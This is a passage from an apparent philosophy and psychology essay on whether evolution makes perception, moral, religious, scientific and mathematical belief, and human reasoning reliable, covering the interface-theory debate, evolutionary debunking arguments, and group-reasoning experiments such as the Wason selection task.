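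The result assumes that the agents can't change how things look to suit the task. If an apple could look one way to a hungry person and another way to someone who wanted to throw it, a different useful fiction could serve each goal. Berke and colleagues think human vision is not that flexible. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. Some experiments seemed to show that wearing a heavy backpack makes a hill look steeper, but the effect disappeared when researchers gave people a different explanation for the backpack. Psychologists still disagree about how far goals and beliefs can alter perception, and Berke and colleagues make their argument conditional on the answer.

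Their conclusion that people probably "perceive the world as it is, after all" is too strong. Their winning agents see only two colours, so they can tell only whether there is a little salt or a lot. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, such an agent has high Cartesian reliability, since it is right whenever it takes a level to be low, but it misses nearly every finer truth about salt. The simulation also assumes that the world contains resources in a real order. It can show that selection preserves this order in perception, but it can't test Hoffman's claim that space and time are themselves part of the interface.

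Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, supplies a proof to go with the simulations, and a more modest conclusion. Like Berke and colleagues, he assumes a single way of perceiving that serves every task. For any two states of the world, he measures how differently the creature's tasks treat them:

σ²(*w*₁, *w*₂) = the average, over all its tasks, of (*f*(*w*₁) − *f*(*w*₂))²

Suppose half of a frog's visits to pools are for laying eggs and half are for feeding. Fresh water and very salty water are both worth 0 for laying eggs, but for feeding, fresh water is worth 10 and very salty water is worth 0. Then σ² is ½ × 0² + ½ × 10² = 50. Dalla Riva shows that perceiving two states as the same adds to the creature's errors whenever σ² is above zero, but not when it is zero. If the frog visited pools only to lay eggs, σ² for these two pools would be zero, and the frog could safely confuse them,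 as Hoffman said.

Selection should therefore preserve exactly the distinctions a creature needs for its tasks, as far as its brain has room for them. Dalla Riva calls this "ecological veridicality". On the selected-effect account of function, preserving those distinctions would then be one of perception's functions. The proof gives no reason to expect accuracy about differences that never mattered to any task.

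### When one bit beats one and a half

Neither the creature with more information about its world nor the creature with less always does better. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) shows why, using a world small enough to check every possibility.

The world has four equally likely states, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11. The three tasks are to name the left digit, to name the right digit and to say whether the digits differ. A representation sorts the four states into groups, and the creature can't tell apart states in the same group. The table gives the best possible score on each task for three of the 15 ways to sort the states.

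| Groups | Information kept | Left digit | Right digit | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 and 01; 10 and 11 | 1 bit | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 00 and 10; 01; 11 | 1.5 bits | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| Each state separate | 2 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |

One bit of information narrows four equally likely possibilities to two. Half the time, the creature in the middle row can identify the exact state, which gives it two bits. The other half of the time it is left with two possibilities, which gives it one bit, so it averages 1.5 bits. Yet it scores 75 per cent on the left-digit task, while a creature with one bit gets everything right. The 1.5-bit creature has more information, but its largest group contains one state that starts with 0 and one that starts with 1.

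The one-bit creature does better with less information because it keeps a different distinction, so its success doesn't show that ignorance is an advantage. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues also compared every representation with every finer one that keeps all its distinctions and adds more. In 135 such comparisons, the finer representation scored higher 90 times and equally well 45 times. It never scored lower, since a creature can ignore a distinction it doesn't need. Only the representation that separates all four states gets all three tasks completely right.

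Costs can change the verdict. Averaged over the three tasks, with the best answers for each, full separation scores 100 per cent and the one-bit grouping 67 per cent. Full separation needs one more bit, so it is the better of the two only if a bit costs less than a third of what a right answer is worth. For a creature that only ever has to name the left digit, the extra bit is a waste at any price. (The model measures correct answers rather than offspring, so it can't show which creature would actually spread.)

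The third task also helps to explain an objection to the interface theory from the philosopher Manolo Martínez, whose 2019 paper *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* offered a family of counterexamples. According to Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues, his point concerns information that is useful only in combination. In their own model, neither digit alone helps to determine whether the two digits differ, but together they settle it. Similarly, suppose a plant's berries are safe when they are red and the leaves are smooth, or when they are green and the leaves are hairy, and poisonous otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, berry colour alone doesn't predict safety, and neither does leaf texture. An animal whose senses kept only the signals that predicted payoffs individually would lose both colour and texture, and would have to guess.

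Changing environments are another reason to keep information that has no present use. Suppose a parasite spreads through moderately salty pools, so that eggs now do best in saltier ones. A frog that perceives salt levels in order can learn the new preference, but a frog to which fresh and very salty pools look the same cannot. Mattes discusses environmental change in a 2026 paper against Hoffman's book *The Case Against Reality*, and uses code and data that Berke and colleagues published.

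The obvious weakness of this argument is that natural selection has no foresight. As Angelucci notes in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, gathering apparently useless information lowers an organism's fitness at once, even if it raises fitness in the long run. If the parasite comes once in 10,000 years, the frogs that could have adapted may have died out long before, because seeing more than they needed to made them less fit. Environmental change favours accuracy only when it comes often enough, or when the extra accuracy lowers fitness very little in the meantime.

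### What these models leave out

All these models are about perception and simple choice. A creature gets a signal, picks one of a few options and receives a payoff. Worden's *Three-Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) argues that they are too simple even as models of perception, and that fitness beats truth only when an animal has very few actions to choose from. A bee landing on a flower has to adjust its flight continually, and an error about where the petals are could be harmful at any moment. Worden proposes that the pressure to get a decision right depends on how often an animal faces it as well as on how much harm a mistake does. By that measure, few things matter more than the layout of nearby space. This is a good reason to expect animals to be accurate about the distances they move through, though Worden's evidence that they come close to the best possible accuracy is partly informal,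 such as how well tiny insects land on uneven surfaces.

The simulated creatures don't reason explicitly. They never draw a conclusion from two premises, doubt what they see or listen to an argument, so results about their perception can't settle how reliable human reasoning is.

Hoffman's own argument relies on explicit reasoning. Critics have objected that it refutes itself, since scientists discovered evolution by looking at animals and fossils, which on his view are only icons. *Objects of consciousness*, which he wrote with Chetan Prakash, replies that there is no contradiction, because if perception evolved, game theory predicts that it tracks fitness rather than truth, and if it didn't evolve, science has no other account of it.

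The reply shows that the view is consistent, but anyone who accepts the view still has an undercutting defeater for the observations that supported evolution. Hoffman could answer that logic and mathematics are trustworthy even if perception isn't, and that they are enough to get from the icons to a theory of what lies behind them. His evolutionary games don't support that answer, because none of the players in them can do mathematics.

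## Which kinds of belief evolutionary debunking threatens

Plantinga argued that naturalists have a reason to distrust all their beliefs at once. Many other philosophers think that evolution gives people no reason to doubt that there is a tiger in front of them, but does give them a reason to doubt that they have special duties to their children, or that God exists. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, set out the form that these narrower arguments share:

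1. Some process explains why a person believes something.
2. That process is "off-track", meaning that it produces beliefs in a way that doesn't depend on whether they are true.
3. So the person's belief is unjustified.

The philosopher Richard Joyce illustrates the idea with a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Suppose a man has believed this for years, then discovers beyond doubt that he believes it only because someone once slipped him the pill. Joyce thinks the discovery should undermine his confidence, and that seems right.

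But Napoleon did lose at Waterloo. The discovery about the pill is only an undercutting defeater, and the man can find better support for his belief at a library. Similarly, if evolution debunks a moral or religious belief, the belief may still be true, and someone may still find good reasons for it.

### What each step requires

Almost every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with its truth. In *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, Noah McKay (2023) gives the example of someone who believes he is sitting at a red table partly because the lights are on. The lights would be on even if the table were another colour, but his belief is justified because it also depends on the table's colour. Similarly, if a pill gave someone a belief about a battle, the pill would matter much less if he had also read three histories of the battle. A debunker therefore has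 to show that a process that doesn't track the truth was the main cause of the belief, or that it kept any more truth-sensitive process from correcting the belief.

Isserow argues in *Evolutionary Hypotheses and Moral Skepticism* that a debunking argument is only as strong as the evidence for its evolutionary story. Kahane agrees that the evolutionary stories about morality are far from complete, but adds that no particular story has to be right, as long as some story of this kind probably is. If a moral tendency spread by genetic accident rather than by selection, the case for debunking it would be stronger, because the process would be even more like tossing a coin.

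Witteveen (2021), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments and the explanatory scope of natural selection*, discusses the objection that debunkers misunderstand how much selection can explain. Selection can explain why a tendency is common in a population, but arguably not why a particular person has it. This limit seems to matter less than it sounds, because if a factory fault explains why most thermometers of a certain make read too high, anyone who owns one has a reason to doubt its readings.

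"Off-track" also has several meanings, which McKay distinguishes. A belief is "insensitive" if the person would have held it even if it had been false. The man, for example, would still have believed that Napoleon lost if Napoleon had won. A belief is "unsafe" if the person could easily have been wrong, as the man could have been if half the pills in the jar made people believe that Napoleon won. Some debunkers claim instead that the facts play no part in explaining the belief.

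### A test for each domain

Wilkins and Griffiths, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, propose testing whether beliefs about a subject helped our ancestors survive and reproduce because the beliefs were true. If so, they say that a "Milvian bridge" connects truth with evolutionary success in that domain. The name comes from a battle near Rome in 312, which Constantine won, according to tradition, because his Christian beliefs were true and his opponents' were false.

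Everyday beliefs about one's surroundings pass this test. A woman who believes there is a cliff ahead stops walking, and this saves her life because there really is a cliff.

Stich objected that selection favours fitness (success in reproducing) rather than truth. Wilkins and Griffiths, like Graham, reply that the two are not alternatives. They give the example of frogs that signal to each other by waving a back leg. Biologists can sensibly ask whether leg-waving evolved because it is quiet or because it works in noisy places. The second answer is probably right, since the frogs that do it tend to live by loud, fast streams. But it makes no sense to ask whether it evolved because it works in noisy places or because it increases fitness, since it increases fitness by working in noisy places. In the same way, a creature's beliefs can increase its fitness by being true.

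Wilkins and Griffiths add that the human brain is about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its oxygen. They argue that an organ that uses so much energy must have done something useful, and they find it hard to see what cognition's basic function could be if not tracking truth. They explain many human errors as the result of limited resources. On their view, evolution produces creatures that get as much relevant truth as their resources allow and tolerate no more error than they must.

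This clears up a confusion, but it doesn't show that everyday beliefs are reliable, because some creatures' constraints allow them very few true beliefs. A hare's mechanism for detecting foxes may have the function of tracking the truth and still be wrong nearly every time. If every error counts as a trade-off the creature had to make, no amount of error could show that its beliefs weren't tracking the truth.

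It may be better to argue in the other direction, starting from the fact that people plainly know there are trees and cups. Evolution can then help explain how they became good at knowing such things. This won't reassure someone who doubts that there are trees, but someone with that doubt isn't entitled to rely on biology.

Some everyday beliefs don't seem to come from any attempt to find the truth. Ryan McKay and Dennett concluded that the most likely case of selection for false beliefs is people's unrealistically high opinion of themselves and their prospects. People also tend to take credit for their successes and blame others for their failures. If such beliefs help because they are encouraging, they would help whether or not they were true. People may therefore be very reliable about their physical surroundings but quite unreliable about the reasons for their own failures.

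### Street's dilemma

The best-known debunking argument about morality targets realists about value, who think some things are good or bad, or right or wrong, regardless of anyone's attitudes to them. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) starts from the claim that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value.

Almost everywhere, people think they should return favours and that they owe more to their own children than to strangers. Parents who cared for their children left more descendants than parents who didn't, and returning favours has similar evolutionary explanations. Chimpanzees seem to feel some pull towards helping those who have groomed them. Street thinks selection shaped unreflective feelings like the chimpanzees', and that these feelings in turn shaped people's moral judgments, which are not themselves inherited. If humans had evolved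 to be more like lions, men might feel called upon to kill other men's children, and the mothers might not hold it against them.

Realists then have to explain how this influence is related to the moral truth. Street argues that they have two options, both of them bad:

- **There is no relation.** Selection has then pushed people's values in directions that have nothing to do with the truth. They are like sailors who set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides steer. They might arrive, but only by an extraordinary coincidence, so most of their moral beliefs are probably false.
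- **Selection favoured people who could grasp moral truths.** This is a scientific claim, and it has to compete with other explanations of the same facts. Street thinks that it loses.

Street calls the rival explanation the "adaptive link account". On this account, a value judgment links a situation to a useful response, rather as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot stove. People who judged that they should look after their children did look after them, and so left more descendants, whether or not the judgment was true.

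Street thinks this explanation is better in three ways. It is simpler, because it doesn't need independent moral truths. It is clearer, because nobody has explained how grasping such truths would have helped anyone have children. It also explains more, including why many people feel that outsiders deserve worse treatment than members of their own group. Realists who think this feeling is mistaken can't explain it as a perception of moral truth, but the adaptive link account can point out that people who favoured their own group tended to help relatives and those likely to return the help.

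The same reasoning doesn't undermine vision. To explain why it helped people to notice predators, a biologist has to mention predators, which would have eaten anyone who failed to notice them. But a biologist can explain why it helped people to value their children by referring only to children and parental care. The explanation doesn't need the fact (if it is one) that children are valuable, since that fact couldn't have physically harmed anyone who missed it.

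Street finds it implausible that people's moral beliefs are mostly false, so she rejects realism instead. In her view, what is valuable ultimately depends on what people value, and a person's moral judgment is mistaken when it wouldn't survive scrutiny in light of their other judgments. Joyce accepts the sceptical conclusion about morality, but thinks people may have practical reasons to keep moral talk as a fiction.

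As Kahane points out, these arguments threaten moral beliefs only if there are moral truths that don't depend on people's attitudes. If evolution gave a person her liking for coffee, that doesn't undermine her belief that she likes it, because the belief is about her own attitude.

Pain looks like a difficult case for Street, since it seems bad whatever anyone thinks about it. She replies that the realist has to choose a definition. If pain is a sensation that the sufferer is inclined to avoid, its badness depends partly on the sufferer's attitude. If it is just a certain sensation, someone who took a drug might enjoy it, and then it is hard to see why it would still be bad. But a realist can accept that pain is bad because of how the sufferer reacts to it, as long as she holds that it would be bad even if everyone, including the sufferer, sincerely judged that it wasn't.

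### Whether reflection can correct the bias

The philosopher William FitzPatrick argues that people can reason about morality by standards of their own, much as they do in mathematics, rather than simply acting on the feelings evolution gave them. He thinks people who condemn the Taliban's treatment of girls do so because they see that it is cruel and unjust and that this makes it wrong. On his view, moral facts help to explain moral beliefs. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* similarly argues that a purely causal explanation of a competent person's mathematical beliefs would be incomplete, and that the same may be true of ethics.

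Street accepts that reflection has greatly changed people's values, but argues that it always tests some value judgments against others. If the judgments people start with are mostly wrong, reflection mostly tests wrong judgments against other wrong ones. McKay compares FitzPatrick to a lab assistant who hands a scientist bad data and says not to worry, because careful thought will lead to the right conclusions anyway.

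A realist could also suggest that moral insight is a by-product of some other ability, as skill at astrophysics presumably is. Street replies that such a specialised ability would be as unlikely to appear by accident as the human eye. If it grew out of a simpler ability to grasp moral truths, the realist has to explain that ability instead.

The lab assistant example is a good reply to anyone who thinks that reflection can start from nothing. It is less convincing if evolution has influenced some of our values more than others. Kahane notes that people's values vary so much between and within cultures that evolution is unlikely to explain all of them directly. If we could tell which values it had influenced most, we could rely on those less and on the others more. Even then, Kahane warns, very many values would be suspect, including the beliefs that pleasure is good and pain is bad.

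### Whether survival is good

Natural selection may have pushed people towards moral truths even if those truths had no influence on it. The philosopher David Enoch assumes that survival or reproductive success is at least somewhat good. Selection favoured judgments that helped people to survive, and if survival is good, many of those judgments will be true. The goodness of survival would then explain the match between what people value and what is valuable, so the match would not be a coincidence.

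Street would say that this begs the question, since people would think that survival is good whether or not it was. The man who took the pill could similarly argue that he was lucky, because the pill made him believe that Napoleon lost and Napoleon did lose. Enoch's version is better, because one assumption explains why many different judgments are true. It shows how realists could be right about morality. But it gives someone who has come to doubt that survival is good no reason to stop doubting it.

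Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, tries to avoid choosing between Street's two options. He argues that one is acceptable to a realist if a certain claim about value is true, and the other if it is false. Applied to survival, the argument would be roughly that if survival is good, evolution pushed people in the right direction, and if it isn't, people are badly wrong about value and a realist should admit it. Either way the realist has an answer, but she can't tell which one to give without knowing whether survival is good.

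### Whether debunkers need moral assumptions

Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, asks what rule about evidence the debunking argument relies on. The rule might be that people should give up a belief unless they have a good reason, independent of the beliefs in question, to think it true. Moral beliefs may well fail this requirement, but so do beliefs based on the senses, since nobody can check all her senses without using any of them. This rule leads to doubt about everything, and that doubt doesn't depend on any claim about evolution.

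Vavova prefers the rule that people should give up a belief when they have good reason to think it is mistaken. Under this rule, a debunker must show that the moral beliefs evolution favoured differ from the true ones. This is easy for racial prejudice, since suspicion of people who look different may once have been useful, and most people now think racial discrimination is wrong. But that argument relies on a moral belief. If debunkers set aside all moral beliefs, morality could be about anything, and they cannot tell whether the beliefs evolution favoured are true. If they may assume that racism is wrong, realists may assume that pain is bad and survival is good, and then many of the beliefs evolution favoured seem to be true.

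The Napoleon pill case suggests that Vavova asks for too much. The man can see that the pill is not a reliable guide to who won at Waterloo without knowing who won, and he should suspend judgment even though he has no reason to think that Napoleon won. Vavova could reply that the man does know what sort of fact is in question. The result depended on what some armies did in 1815, and the pill had no contact with them.

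To argue that evolution shaped our moral beliefs without any contact with moral truths, a debunker has to know roughly what those truths depend on. Evolution had plenty of contact with them if they depend on what makes creatures suffer or flourish, but it may have had none if they depend on something else. So a debunker needs no assumptions about which acts are wrong, but probably does need one about what makes acts wrong.

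Vavova concludes that debunking arguments work best when they have modest aims, because people then have more beliefs left with which to judge the arguments. In one of her examples, studies found that employers looking at identical CVs preferred applicants with stereotypically white names to those with stereotypically black names. An employer who learns this has good reason to doubt her own first impressions, because she already believes that names are irrelevant to the job. She doesn't need an evolutionary explanation of the bias.

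### Whether selection would favour true religious belief

Psychologists have several evolutionary explanations of religion. On some of them, religious belief was useful in itself. People who thought a god was watching them may have cheated less, or shared rituals may have shown who was loyal to the group. On others, religion is a by-product of a tendency to see minds and purposes even where there are none, which evolved because it is dangerous to overlook an enemy in the bushes. This tendency can make a beautiful sunset or the birth of a child seem like a message from someone.

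None of these explanations depends on whether any god exists. Belief in a watchful god, for example, would make people cheat less even if there were no such god. Wilkins and Griffiths therefore find no Milvian bridge for religion. They explain Constantine's victory by the solidarity of his mostly Christian troops. They also remark that no serious theologian would compare two religions by how many children their followers raise.

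In *Did natural selection select for true religious beliefs?*, Van Eyghen and Bennett (2020) take opposite sides. Van Eyghen thinks true religious beliefs could help people cope with a spiritual environment, as true beliefs about cliffs help them cope with a physical one. He borrows the philosopher William Alston's idea that religious experience provides a map of this environment. People can test such a map by how well it helps them interact with God, much as they test their beliefs about a friend's feelings by how well they get on with the friend. Van Eyghen says true beliefs could in this way lead to a holier life, but he grants that this wouldn't work if there were no spiritual realm.

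Bennett denies that the truth of religious beliefs can be linked to evolutionary success, and he seems to be right. Celibate monks show that a holier life does not always mean more surviving children. Van Eyghen may fairly assume a spiritual realm in his argument, just as the argument about cliffs assumes that there are cliffs. But the usual explanations of religion work equally well without gods, whereas nobody can explain why beliefs about cliffs saved lives without mentioning cliffs. A theist who thinks that God guided evolution will say that these explanations of religion are incomplete, but she needs some other reason to think so.

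Moral philosophers can escape the argument by denying that morality is a matter of independent facts. Some theologians, such as Don Cupitt, have similarly tried to do without supernatural claims, but most believers think there really is a God.

Believers have a better reply if they have reasons for their belief. Someone who believes in God because she finds the cosmological argument convincing (roughly, that the universe must have had a cause) isn't relying on a tendency to see minds in nature. She may be wrong, but a critic has to find a fault in the argument to show this. If she would have believed anyway and found the argument later, she has some reason to check whether it persuades people who didn't already agree with its conclusion.

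### Science and mathematics

If natural selection explains why people are good at noticing cliffs, that explanation seems to give them no reason to trust their reasoning about quantum mechanics or calculus, because their ancestors' survival did not depend on being right about either.

Wilkins and Griffiths reply that science has an indirect bridge. Scientists give evidence and arguments for their conclusions and methods, and these ultimately have to satisfy the same judgment people use in everyday life. An astronomer has no evolved sense for the moon's orbit, but anyone can look up and see whether an eclipse begins when she said it would. People can test a telescope by reading a distant sign through it and then walking up to the sign to check.

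Criticism from colleagues helps too, as Boudry and Vlerick argued against Plantinga. A scientist's rivals have something to gain by finding her mistakes, and later researchers who build on her results are likely to notice if they don't work. Over many rounds of criticism, a theory can become much more reliable than the people who proposed it. These corrections needn't undermine everyday beliefs either. The physicist Arthur Eddington pointed out that, according to physics, his solid writing table was mostly empty space. This changed what people thought a solid table was, but it gave Eddington no reason to doubt that the table would hold his papers.

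These checks support a theory only as far as someone can test it. Physicists have several interpretations of quantum mechanics that predict the same results in every experiment so far. To choose between them, they have to rely on judgments about what is simple or plausible, and they can't check those judgments by observation as they can check the prediction of an eclipse.

Street can explain why morality doesn't get the same help. Scientific reasoning also starts from people's existing beliefs, but she sees no reason to suppose that those beliefs are mostly wrong. In ethics, even when a theory fits everyone's moral judgments perfectly, nothing like an eclipse shows that the judgments were right.

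Mathematics is harder to place. Korman, in *Debunking arguments*, lists it with logic, colour and time among many subjects that face such arguments. Simple arithmetic probably passes the test. If three lions go into a cave and two come out, anyone who thinks the cave is now empty may be killed, and the explanation has to include the fact that one lion is left.

In more advanced work, mathematicians can check a proof one small step at a time, and engineers test a good deal of mathematics whenever they build a bridge. But proofs start from assumptions, called axioms, and some axioms about infinite sets have no obvious practical test. The case for trusting people's sense that these axioms are true is therefore weaker than the case for trusting their ability to count lions.

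### Whether the doubt can be contained

Debunking arguments often undermine more beliefs than their proponents intend. Most people think it is acceptable to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push someone in front of it to save five. The psychologist Joshua Greene suggests that evolution gave people a horror of violence at close quarters, but not of killing someone by pulling a lever. Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer take this as a reason to distrust intuitions like the one against pushing and to favour utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being.

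Kahane replies that evolution probably also explains why people care about others at all. If that concern is suspect, extending it to everyone doesn't make it less suspect. He compares this to a man who spends his life counting the blades of grass in his garden. Someone could tell him that his grass is nothing special and that he should count all the grass in the world, but if counting grass is pointless, he would do better to stop.

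A more serious worry is that the doubt will spread to beliefs about evidence. People think that if every tiger they have met ate meat, they have reason to believe the next one will. Street thinks her dilemma also applies to realists about such reasons for belief. But then, as Vavova objects, a debunker would be giving people a reason to distrust their judgments about reasons. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes a common response to Street, that nobody should accept an argument against moral realism if it also implies that what people have reason to believe depends on their attitudes.

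The spread is less alarming than it seems, because Wilkins and Griffiths's test applies to the habit of learning from past tigers as well as to the philosophical belief that past tigers provide a reason to expect the next one to eat meat. The habit passes because it helped people's ancestors by giving them true beliefs about tigers. The belief that this reason would hold whatever anyone's attitudes were may have helped nobody, and may fail. Someone could give up that belief, or be unsure about it, and still expect the next tiger to eat meat.

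Debunking can therefore weaken some beliefs and not others, but it doesn't divide them neatly into the justified and the unjustified. Kahane suggests that if evolution has influenced only some of a person's values, and to different degrees, she should lower her confidence in each according to how much evolution has influenced it. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, finds weaknesses in the principles Joyce and Street rely on and proposes one based on calibration, the idea that a person's confidence should match how reliable she can expect her judgment to be.

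For this she needs to know how often she is right about particular subjects, and she can get only a rough idea of that from evolution. She may have good reason to trust her eyes on a mountain path and her arithmetic at the shops, but less reason to trust her feeling that a stranger deserves less than a cousin. Experiments are a better guide to how well she reasons about probabilities or judges an argument she dislikes.

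## What experiments show about how people reason

Psychologists have tested human reasoning since the 1960s, and many of their results show people reasoning badly. These errors alone can't show what reasoning is for, since a thing can fail at its purpose, so it is more useful to ask when people go wrong and in which direction. The table compares what one would expect to see if reasoning serves truth, if it serves persuasion, and if it serves truth but desire interferes with it, as Aquinas thought.

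| | Serves truth | Serves persuasion | Serves truth, but desire interferes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for reasons when nothing is at stake | On both sides | Mostly on one's own side | On both sides |
| Looking for reasons when one answer is more welcome | On both sides | Mostly on one's own side | Mostly on the welcome side |
| Judging arguments | Equally strict with all | Stricter with opponents' | Stricter with unwelcome ones |
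| Arguing with people who disagree | Helps by adding information | Helps a great deal | Helps if the others want something different |

Logic puzzles are useful here because hardly anyone cares which answer is right. If people reason one-sidedly even about puzzles, desire can't be the whole explanation. The explanation in the first column is harder to rule out, because someone who wants the truth but has little time may stop at the first answer that seems right.

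### Reasoning as a tool for argument

The best-known case for the second column is Mercier and Sperber's *Why do humans reason?* (2011), which uses "reasoning" in a narrow sense. People reach most conclusions without any awareness of how they got there, as when someone sees a friend's face and realises she is upset. They reason, in this sense, only when they consider reasons for a conclusion as well as the conclusion itself.

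Mercier and Sperber argue that the main function of reasoning is to produce and evaluate arguments. They mean "function" in the selected-effect sense, and they allow that a trait can have several functions. Human feet are for both running and walking, but their shape suits walking better, which is evidence that walking is their main function.

Their evolutionary story begins with the risk of listening to other people. A listener who believes everything she hears can be deceived by liars, but if she believes nothing, she misses much useful information. One solution is to believe only people she trusts. But a speaker she doesn't trust may still convince her by showing that his claim follows from things she already believes. People who can make and judge such arguments can share more information.

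The theory therefore predicts that a speaker who wants to convince others will look for arguments for his own side and leave the objections to his listeners, and that listeners will judge arguments more critically. In an interview with ProSocial World (2018), Mercier and Sperber described people who reason alone as biased, because they look for reasons to support what they already think, and lazy, because they hardly check whether those reasons are good.

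This theory is less cynical than it may sound, because it requires people to be fairly good at telling good arguments from bad ones. If listeners found both equally convincing, listening to arguments would leave them worse off, and they would do better to stop.

### Four cards

The most famous reasoning puzzle is the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. In a typical version, participants see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether this rule is true: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

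The answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The 4 is irrelevant, because the rule doesn't say that only vowels go with even numbers. Most people choose E and 4, or just E. Only about one person in ten gets it right.

In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the task to 32 students working alone and to 20 groups of five or six. Nine per cent of the individuals and 75 per cent of the groups solved it. Later experiments found smaller but still large differences. Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu found 9 per cent for individuals and 50 per cent for groups, and Mercier and other colleagues found 20 and 63 per cent.

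Some of this gain arises because a group is more likely than a single student to include someone who finds the answer. If each student has a 9 per cent chance of finding it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.91⁵ = 38 per cent in a group of five and 43 per cent in a group of six. So even if every such student had convinced the rest of the group, only about 40 per cent of Moshman and Geil's groups should have succeeded. The other successful groups probably worked the answer out together. For example, one student might have noticed that the 4 can't break the rule, and another that the 7 can.

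Mercier and Sperber reject the idea that people simply try harder in company. Groups usually achieve less than their members' abilities would lead us to expect, and paying people for right answers doesn't improve their performance on this task. Disagreement seems to matter more. In *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (2024), Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford analysed 500 online conversations in which small groups discussed the cards, and found that groups with more varied ideas benefited more from talking.

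When the members of a group already agree, however, they give reasons that nobody challenges, and Mercier and Sperber note that such groups tend to end up with more extreme views than they began with. For example, a committee whose members all think that a boiler is safe may become more confident of this after discussing it.

### Arguments or confidence

In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) used another puzzle to test whether groups do well only because people who are right sound more confident. Participants were told that Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at Patrick, and that Paul is married and Patrick isn't. They had to decide whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one.

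Most people say there is no way to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. But the answer is yes. If she is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't. If she isn't married, Paul is looking at her.

The researchers recruited 215 people online and showed each of them a written argument against the answer they had given. The argument came from another participant and gave no sign of how confident that person was. Of the 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer, 65 (39 per cent) switched to the right one, and nearly all of them could then explain it. None of the 19 people who had understood the puzzle from the start changed their minds. People who were very sure of their wrong answer were as likely to switch as people who weren't.

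In a further test, the researchers changed the question so that "there is no way to tell" became the right answer, but showed people the same arguments as before. Only one person in 26 was persuaded. The argument had evidently worked in the earlier test because it was sound, not because of its wording.

Trouche and colleagues also gave the original puzzle to students in Switzerland. The share who solved it rose from 22 per cent working alone to 63 per cent after a group discussion. Of the 22 groups analysed, 11 had at least one member who had already found the answer, and all 11 adopted it. In four of those 11, the most confident member had been wrong.

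Confidence did matter in one experiment. Groups of ten-year-olds worked on a puzzle about a stamp collector who buys and sells the same stamp more than once. Thirteen groups included a child who had solved it, but only eight of these accepted the right answer, and the researchers found no clear sign that being right swayed a group more than being confident. So people don't always recognise a good argument, even from a member of their own group.

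These puzzles also have answers that anyone can check in a minute. Nobody can prove their answer in a discussion of immigration or the existence of God, so it is less clear that the person with the best arguments will win.

### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

A more direct test of the theory examines how strictly people judge their own arguments when they don't recognise them. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) asked 237 people online to solve five logic problems and give a reason for each answer. The participants then saw the problems again, each with an answer and a reason that supposedly came from someone else.

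For one problem, the researchers told each participant that she had given a different answer from her real one, and presented her real answer and reason as a stranger's. Just over half of the participants later said they had noticed the switch. Of those who hadn't, 56 per cent rejected their own argument. They rejected 66 per cent of the bad arguments and 41 per cent of the good ones. In a second experiment, the overall rejection rate was 58 per cent.

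The result has limits. People who had originally got the problem right were more likely to notice the switch, so the analysis left out many of the best reasoners. The participants who remained also turned down four in ten of their own good arguments, so they were not expert judges. Still, desire can't easily explain why these people accepted reasons from themselves that they wouldn't accept from a stranger, because nobody has much reason to want a particular answer to a logic problem.

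However, the participants disagreed with the supposed stranger, since the researchers had told them that their own answer was different. So people may be strict with conclusions they reject, whoever argues for them, and lenient with conclusions they accept. Mercier and Sperber (2019) report that when people read equally strong arguments from sources they trusted or distrusted, the source didn't seem to affect their ratings. Mercier and Sperber compare this to a mathematical proof, which is as convincing from a scoundrel as from an honest person.

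### Whether groups are what reasoning is for

These experiments fit the persuasion column of the table better than the other two, but they also suggest a fourth possibility, that reasoning is for finding the truth together with other people. If one person looks for everything in favour of a plan and another looks for everything against it, neither has to do both jobs. Together they may find the truth faster than two people who each try to be fair, as long as both will give way to the better argument. Lawyers in a trial divide the work this way, even though the purpose of the trial is to find out who committed the crime.

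It is hard to see what experiment could distinguish this view from Mercier and Sperber's theory. Both predict that speakers will argue one-sidedly, listeners will demand good arguments, and groups will reason successfully. They differ over whether reasoning evolved because speakers gain by persuading others or because everyone gains by being right more often. Mercier and Sperber stress that argument improves the information people share, so truth is part of why reasoning exists on their account too.

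This is less reassuring for someone who reasons alone, because no one is arguing against her. She may feel that she has examined a question thoroughly when she has only collected arguments for one side. According to the theory, she could get some of the benefit of a group by looking for someone who disagrees with her. People seem able to find objections to other people's claims. In one study that Mercier and Sperber describe, mock jurors reached a verdict, and nearly all of them could then argue against an alternative one.

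### Wanting a conclusion to be true

In motivated reasoning, people's wishes affect how they reach their conclusions. The psychologist Ziva Kunda made the classic case that this happens in a 1990 review. She distinguished the wish to be accurate from the wish to reach a particular conclusion, and argued that people with the second wish still can't believe whatever they like, because they have to find reasons that seem good enough. Their wishes affect which memories and rules of thumb they use to find those reasons. This agrees with the idea that people can't consciously decide to believe something for a reward.

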